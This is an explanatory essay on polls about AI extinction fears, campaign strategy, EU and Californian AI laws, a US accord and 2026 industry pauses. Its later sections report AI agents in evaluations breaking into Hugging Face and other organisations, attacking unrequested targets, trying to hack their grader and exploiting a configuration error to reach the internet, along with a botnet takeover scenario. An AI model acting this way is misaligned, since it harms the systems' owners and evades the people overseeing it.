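The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, carried out between 29 May and 3 June. Of those surveyed, 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

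That leaves about 2 per cent who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of the people who expect extinction. Among everybody else, about one in eighteen named AI. The figures are so rounded that there may be no real gap between the two groups. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a leading issue. This is strange, and discouraging for anybody who assumes that people will act once they are convinced.

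Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The survey has a hint of the same pattern for AI. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have had the most contact with AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that the ranking will change only after a crisis, which would be too late if the crisis killed everyone.

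Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary widely with the wording of the question. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that asked whether the growth of AI carried a "high risk" of several outcomes.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
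| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | AI is one of the voter's two top issues | 6% |
| Gallup | October | Technology is the country's most important problem | 1% |

A person who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" and still say that it isn't likely. So the 73 per cent includes many people who are concerned about extinction but don't expect it.

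More people see a high risk of ordinary harms than of extinction, even when they don't have to choose between them. In the October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65 per cent of many jobs disappearing, 62 per cent of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54 per cent of greater inequality. Extinction had the smallest share. As with the headline experiments, this may reflect how likely people think each harm is more than how much they think it would matter. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own, and 52 per cent chose humans while 33 per cent chose AI agents.

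Not every pollster finds that AI ranks low. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* covers spring research by David Shor's firm that found AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. In the firm's March slides (Blue Rose Research, 2026), 57 per cent of respondents said AI was moving too fast, and 79 per cent worried that the government had no plan for the industries it would displace. This contradicts Gallup less than it seems to, because an issue can rank above guns and climate change and still be far behind prices.

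The midterm elections in November gave a more practical test. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one in their community. Some winning candidates, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio, had made the issue central to their campaigns. But when voters had to pick a single top issue from a list, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to exit poll results from CBS News (2026). Most self-identified Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but they mostly voted Republican anyway.

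### Which messages make people act

Politicians can safely ignore a worry that doesn't change votes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which worries about AI might change votes. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they say they want to mobilise the public. They also take the danger of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of it moved them to act. They therefore had no reason to want the extinction message to fail, though they did want to find a message that worked.

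Trippenbach and colleagues start with a Seismic survey from June 2025 of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Asked about particular effects of AI, 57 per cent of respondents were concerned about jobs and 60 per cent about relationships between people. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that in various polls, including Seismic's, around 60 per cent say they are concerned about losing control of AI. These levels of concern alone give a campaigner no reason to prefer one theme to another.

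They therefore ran a test on 20 and 21 October 2025 that forced 1,063 Americans to choose among 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the respondent picked the one most likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative, and the one least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A score of zero means people picked a message as most likely and least likely to make them act about equally often.

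Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three about children also scored well, and their scores were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive more often than as the most persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

The paper's abstract and the summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* both describe existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The detailed results don't quite support that, because the theme ranked worst or second worst for most groups but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

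The test also has limits as a guide for planning a campaign. Its scores are relative, so the theme in last place may still have moved some people, just fewer than the others did. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. Respondents were also predicting what they would do, which is easier than doing it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

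In Gallup's October 2026 table, only 1 per cent of Americans named unemployment or jobs as the country's most important problem, and fewer than half a per cent named the needs of children. These two themes beat other messages about AI, but neither is a leading national issue that AI could simply be tied to.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result for extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so stories about rapidly improving machines feel unrealistic. They also engage more with dangers they can connect to their own experience, which nobody can do with an AI takeover. Psychologists have found each tendency in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies operate for AI. Nuclear war is a difficult case for this theory, because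 the 1983 television film *The Day After* showed it in detail and influenced public opinion. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it implies that the problem with AI is more a lack of precedent than a dislike of thinking about death.

Google searches fit their explanation better. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but stayed far below the level that searches for "AI suicide" reached in August 2025, after news reports about the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero for years and rose at the same time.

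All of this happened before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before Coxon's warning in September. Narayanan and Kapoor think the warning drew wide attention because extinction is so visceral, which is nearly the opposite of what Trippenbach and colleagues would predict. Repeating the message test now might give a different order, but other measures have barely changed so far. Gallup's figure was 1 per cent in August, September and October, although rounding could hide a small rise. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

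### Broad coalition or plain warning

People who fear extinction disagree about what to do with results like these. Some want to campaign on what voters already worry about. Trippenbach and colleagues imagine parents demanding action after a chatbot encourages a child to kill himself. Legislators might respond with compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. All of these measures could later help with more dangerous systems. The writers compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy. They also say this approach could go wrong, because politicians might stop at age limits on chatbots.

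Transformer makes a similar case through interviews with organisers. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, a city used to large demonstrations. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that talk of extinction among rich men in technology won't bring out hundreds of protesters, but jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will. He sees these issues as symptoms of a group of unaccountable investors and executives gathering too much power. John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, worries most about extinction but thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

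Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that takes up everybody's concerns will drop extinction risk when it comes to writing laws. He also fears that the demands that win popular support, such as a moratorium on data centres, often make poor policy. He would rather rely on experts' credibility and on the vague support for regulation that most people already express, and he thinks a badly run popular movement could damage both.

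A family that objects to a data centre's noise and water use, for example, gets what it wants if the company builds in the next state, but the company can still train the model it had planned. Voters told The Argument that they would support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused mass unemployment. Either policy would help the unemployed without making a superintelligent system any safer. The coalition might even split over a sudden halt to AI development. A halt could eliminate many jobs if the investment behind AI collapsed, giving members who had joined to protect jobs a reason to oppose the measure that members afraid of extinction most wanted.

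Some people prefer to state their fears plainly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer, they and their circle have recently shifted strongly towards public outreach. Soares toured with the book and spoke at the San Francisco protest, and in February he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders.

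The best argument for their approach is that a demand to halt the most advanced AI research doesn't make sense without the risk of extinction. If a chatbot gave a teenager bad advice, people would fix the chatbot, not stop the research. A campaign that never mentions extinction can therefore win many fixes without giving voters a reason to support a halt. Voters might also feel used if they joined a campaign about jobs and later learned that its leaders mainly feared something else. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has pointed out that outsiders find it hard to know how far to believe the AI safety community's stated motives.

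Sherman's story supports the plain speakers. He worked in television and video and knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 TIME article in which Yudkowsky wrote that he expected everyone on Earth to die. Sherman now campaigns full time. His is only one case, but a message that does badly with the average respondent can still recruit the few people who go on to organise others, and a test that averages over 1,063 respondents would miss this.

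Plain warnings may also prompt some people to violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. But Transformer argues that decades of frightening warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect, and that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet.

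Campaigners may be able to combine present harms and future catastrophes in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The message that worked with all the groups began with present problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy), moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then came to future catastrophes. The break-in gave listeners a real event that connected the two. However, focus groups are small, and these were reacting to a case for safety guardrails, which is much easier to agree to than a halt.

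Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit either camp because they think the extinction warnings are sincere but mistaken. If they are right, a coalition loses nothing by forgetting about extinction.

### What a ranking by the public can settle

Polls are good evidence of which policies the public would accept. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. That much support would be enough to pass a law on most subjects, but Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that institutions and organised interests mostly decide the outcome when few voters rank an issue highly. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Legislators who side with it are unlikely to lose many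 votes as long as voters care more about inflation.

Polls also bear on legitimacy, and they show more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, the largest group, 47 per cent, chose slowing down, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A government could fairly claim to be doing what the public asked if it imposed safety standards, but it would have to persuade people before ordering a halt, or defend the order on other grounds.

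Public opinion doesn't show how large the risk is. Pandemics ranked low before Covid-19, but that didn't make the virus less dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The panel estimated that preparing would cost most countries a dollar or two per person each year. At least eleven panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009. Governments never carried out most of those recommendations, apparently because voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation.

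High concern is no better as evidence. Most of the third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction have not examined an AI model, and many probably got the idea from the same few news stories. People know things that experts don't about their own jobs, their children and the data centre down the road, so their answers on those subjects contain information about the harm. But their answers about whether anyone could control a superintelligent machine can only reflect what they have heard.

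## What laws and AI companies put first

Most Americans favour safety rules for AI, but few choose a candidate because of them. That gives legislators and AI companies considerable freedom to decide which AI risks to put first. They seldom state their priorities, but their choices show in which rules take effect first, which breaches carry the largest penalties and what makes a company stop work.

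### Matching the instrument to the harm

Liability makes a company pay the people it injures, which gives it a reason to be careful. It can't work if nobody survives to sue, and it works badly even for disasters far smaller than extinction if the damage is more than the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $20 billion on a precaution that would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the precaution saves it only $10 billion on average, half of what it costs.

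Product standards apply before a sale. A standard might require the maker of a hiring tool to test it on men and women with equal qualifications. People know to ask for this test because they have seen hiring tools fail. Bans on particular uses suit harms that authorities can recognise and that bring no benefit worth keeping, and these bans do not restrict the underlying technology.

If the first serious AI failure could be impossible to recover from, rules have to apply before it happens. A regulator could set a capability threshold, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon, test each new model against it, and forbid the release of any model that reaches it until the developer has adequate safeguards. A pause would stop training or release altogether until developers meet stated conditions. A treaty would extend such rules to other countries, since a pause that most countries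 ignore removes little of the risk.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes that duties imposed in advance should depend on how severe and how uncertain a risk is. It draws on the principles of precaution and proportionality, which can conflict here. A restriction justified as a precaution against a grave but uncertain danger may be disproportionate if its burdens outweigh its benefits.

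| Instrument | Mainly suits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Ordinary harms | A surviving victim, a provable cause and a company that can pay |
| Product standards | Ordinary harms | Experience of how similar products fail |
| Bans on particular uses | Ordinary harms | A use that authorities can recognise |
| Audits and incident reports | Both | Access to the company, and failures that somebody notices |
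| Capability thresholds and tests before release | Existential risk | Tests that a model can't fool |
| Pauses | Existential risk | Someone to enforce them, and a good use for the time |
| Treaties | Existential risk | Ways to check what other countries are doing |

Audits help with both concerns because an auditor with access to a company's data and models could find out why a tool scores women lower, or that a model is hiding what it does. Protection for whistleblowers and better computer security also help with both. But auditors find mostly what whoever hires them asks them to look for, and one checking for biological weapons risks won't notice biased résumé scores.

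### What Europe enforces first

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates uses of AI. Its "high-risk" class includes tools for hiring people, detecting exam fraud and predicting crimes. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* describes these tools as threatening mostly fundamental rights. Their makers have to meet requirements before selling them. Amazon's recruiting software would have belonged in the high-risk class.

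A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk". *EU AI Act*, a compliance summary, gives the dividing line as more than 10^25 calculations used in training. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four extra duties:

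- They evaluate the model, which includes attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses.
- They assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay.
- They protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

Systemic risk is much broader than existential risk. It means large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act, gives examples ranging from discriminatory content to "unintended issues of control". The Act's duties on systemic risk therefore serve concerns about both ordinary harms and existential risk, and a developer has some room to decide which gets more of its effort.

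In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus. It moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began in August 2026. Someone who sells a biased hiring tool in Europe therefore has sixteen extra months to comply, while the developer of a very powerful model can already be fined for breaching its duties.

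The EU put systemic risk first in terms of urgency, but the reason it gave was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce them. A few developers of very large models can deal with one office in Brussels, but the high-risk rules cover many kinds of product in 27 countries. The Omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but it explicitly does not require them to look for it.

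In other respects, ordinary harms still come first. The same law added two bans, one on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans cover systems built for these purposes and general ones that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. They start on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the law passed, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the maximum fine for breaking them at €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's turnover. The maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 per cent.

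The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. This power applies to models on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research and development before they reach the market, but Article 55 mentions risks that stem from development, so the boundary isn't entirely clear. The boundary matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models.

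### Two Californian laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, and two weeks later SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Both took effect on 1 January 2026. California thus acted on a distant danger and a present one in the same legislative session, which is some evidence that lawmakers can address both.

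SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

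That threshold is far below extinction, but the law's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows that catastrophic risk has increased. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify as deception.

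SB 243 addresses the kind of harm that drew public attention with the death of Adam Raine. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must try to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

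| Law | Main concern | Applies from | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Bias, errors and unsafe products | December 2027 and August 2028 | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Large-scale harm, including loss of control | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | Fines of up to 3%, withdrawal of the model |
| New EU bans | Sexual abuse through AI images | December 2026 | Fines of up to 7% |
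| California's SB 243 | Harm to chatbot users, especially children | January 2026 | Lawsuits by injured users |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes | January 2026 | State fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 243, an injured user can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the companies with most of the duties under it. SB 53 requires companies to consider catastrophic risk because of how much harm it could do, but it lets them write their own safety plans and train or release models without permission, and it gives nobody the authority to stop them.

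Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar view of such laws in a June 2026 essay, writing that transparency laws and controls on chip exports "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. For the economic disruption AI might cause, Anthropic proposed wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net. The different approaches suit the different risks, because compensation can help people recover from economic losses, but they may not recover from the harms the tests are meant to prevent.

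### A voluntary accord in Washington

President Trump's administration put neither ordinary harms nor existential risk first. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

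The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each will monitor its models during training and use, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee the results. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". None of the four layers mentions bias, fraud, jobs or children.

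The accord therefore puts the more dangerous capabilities first among those companies are supposed to look for. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) makes clear that the accord is voluntary, so a company that found something alarming would decide for itself whether to stop. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due about 120 days after its launch on 4 October.

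### What companies did when their agents broke out

AI companies also set their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. It once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic put the risk of falling behind above its own authority to halt, though it had not changed its mind about the danger.

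Events tested these policies within months. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible.

Afterwards, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how the agents had behaved, and other companies looked for similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. In August, Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model and blamed an error in a test's set-up. Google reported in September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May.

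On 18 August OpenAI also announced a pause in part of its training. It moved resources to safety at the same time, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Training resumed, and in September a model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 25 September OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models, the second such pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Three days later it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

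The second pause lasted only six days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has since added a central system that can stop any model within about 35 seconds and blocks all models if the system itself fails. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that four days into the pause, OpenAI released another model, which the company itself classed as "critical" for its hacking abilities.

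Fear of losing control of an AI system can lead a company to stop training, at least for a few days. By contrast, when Google's image generator produced biased pictures in 2024, the company took that feature offline but kept training models.

### Two readings of the same summer

One could see all this as evidence that the ordinary process of correction works. Somebody noticed the failure, others worked out the cause, and the company changed its systems. Detection also improved, since the victim discovered the intrusion in July, whereas an automated monitor at OpenAI caught the model in September. Even Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, other than the economic and social ones.

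Amodei draws the opposite lesson in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He admits that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but the agents' conduct worries him. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He thinks more capable agents with the same inclinations could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. On this reading, OpenAI could correct the error only because its agents were still weak enough to contain.

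The incidents alone can't show which reading is right, since under both, people will manage to contain systems like these. They differ on whether monitoring will improve faster than the models do, and the record on that is mixed. The repairs after July didn't prevent the September escape, but they may have helped keep it small.

Amodei's own scenario would also be an ordinary harm in the sense used here, though an enormous one. People could presumably clean up the hijacked computers and sue for damages. That makes his case easier to accept, because a government doesn't have to believe AI could cause human extinction to spend money on preventing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It also means the incidents are much better evidence for tests and monitoring than for a permanent ban.

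### From pausing to pacing

In 2023 the demand was for a pause, but by 2026 many people inside the industry preferred the word "pacing". That summer, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to help control the speed of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

Amodei's September essay took up the phrase. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have put the time to much use. Studying the dangers of the models of that period would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models really do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could, he believes, greatly reduce the risk. He is careful to say that pacing doesn't mean halting,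 and proposes three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic has committed to the first step and has begun to work with such evaluators. The third step has barely started. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of a treaty limiting what anyone may build.

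In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He wants Congress to pass a law that requires risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, limits AI systems that build their successors, and controls the general pace of development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. This would close the gap left by laws that apply only once a model is on the market. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for damage and states to stay free to set stricter rules.

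The limit on self-improvement is the most original part. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, and nobody could use it for that purpose sooner except for safety work. Amodei compares this limit to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The wait has a larger effect when development is faster. If building a new model takes four months, a 90-day wait extends the cycle to about seven months. If AI cut the building time to a day, the same wait would allow only about four generations a year.

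Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which would allow about 24 generations a year at that speed. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and suspended general releases of new frontier models. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and related work, and more than 100 people are due to follow. The money and staff involved make this a real change in how the company divides its resources, but it is a modest use of the authority to halt because Anthropic decides when to resume.

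OpenAI answered within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an adjustable limit on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. A company would have to prove that it had dealt with the risks of one level before moving to the next, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. They suggested measuring a model's level by how well it predicts the next piece of text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparisons hard. The proposal doesn't specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

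### Who opposes restraint

Some opponents fear regulators more than AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. This is a fair objection to giving anyone permanent control, but a weaker one to a waiting period, because although a bad official could delay a model for months, a later government could overrule him.

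Le Pogam also thinks that rules only a rich company can follow would let today's leaders shut out everyone else. That suspicion grew in October, after the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is happening in front of a public that distrusts the industry. Amodei's proposals would apply only to the leading companies, so they would be an odd way to keep out small ones, though a small company would eventually have to comply if it grew.

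Competition is the more practical obstacle. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay halves its lead. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November. Shortly before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, nearly every major technology company had signed a different letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Anthropic did not sign it. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, a waiting period cannot remove the copies people already have.

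Amodei hopes that by staying ahead, Anthropic can draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz objects that this also draws them into a race to superintelligence, and that the standard of safety at the top is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that made every company behave like Anthropic would raise their standards, but not enough to make them safe.
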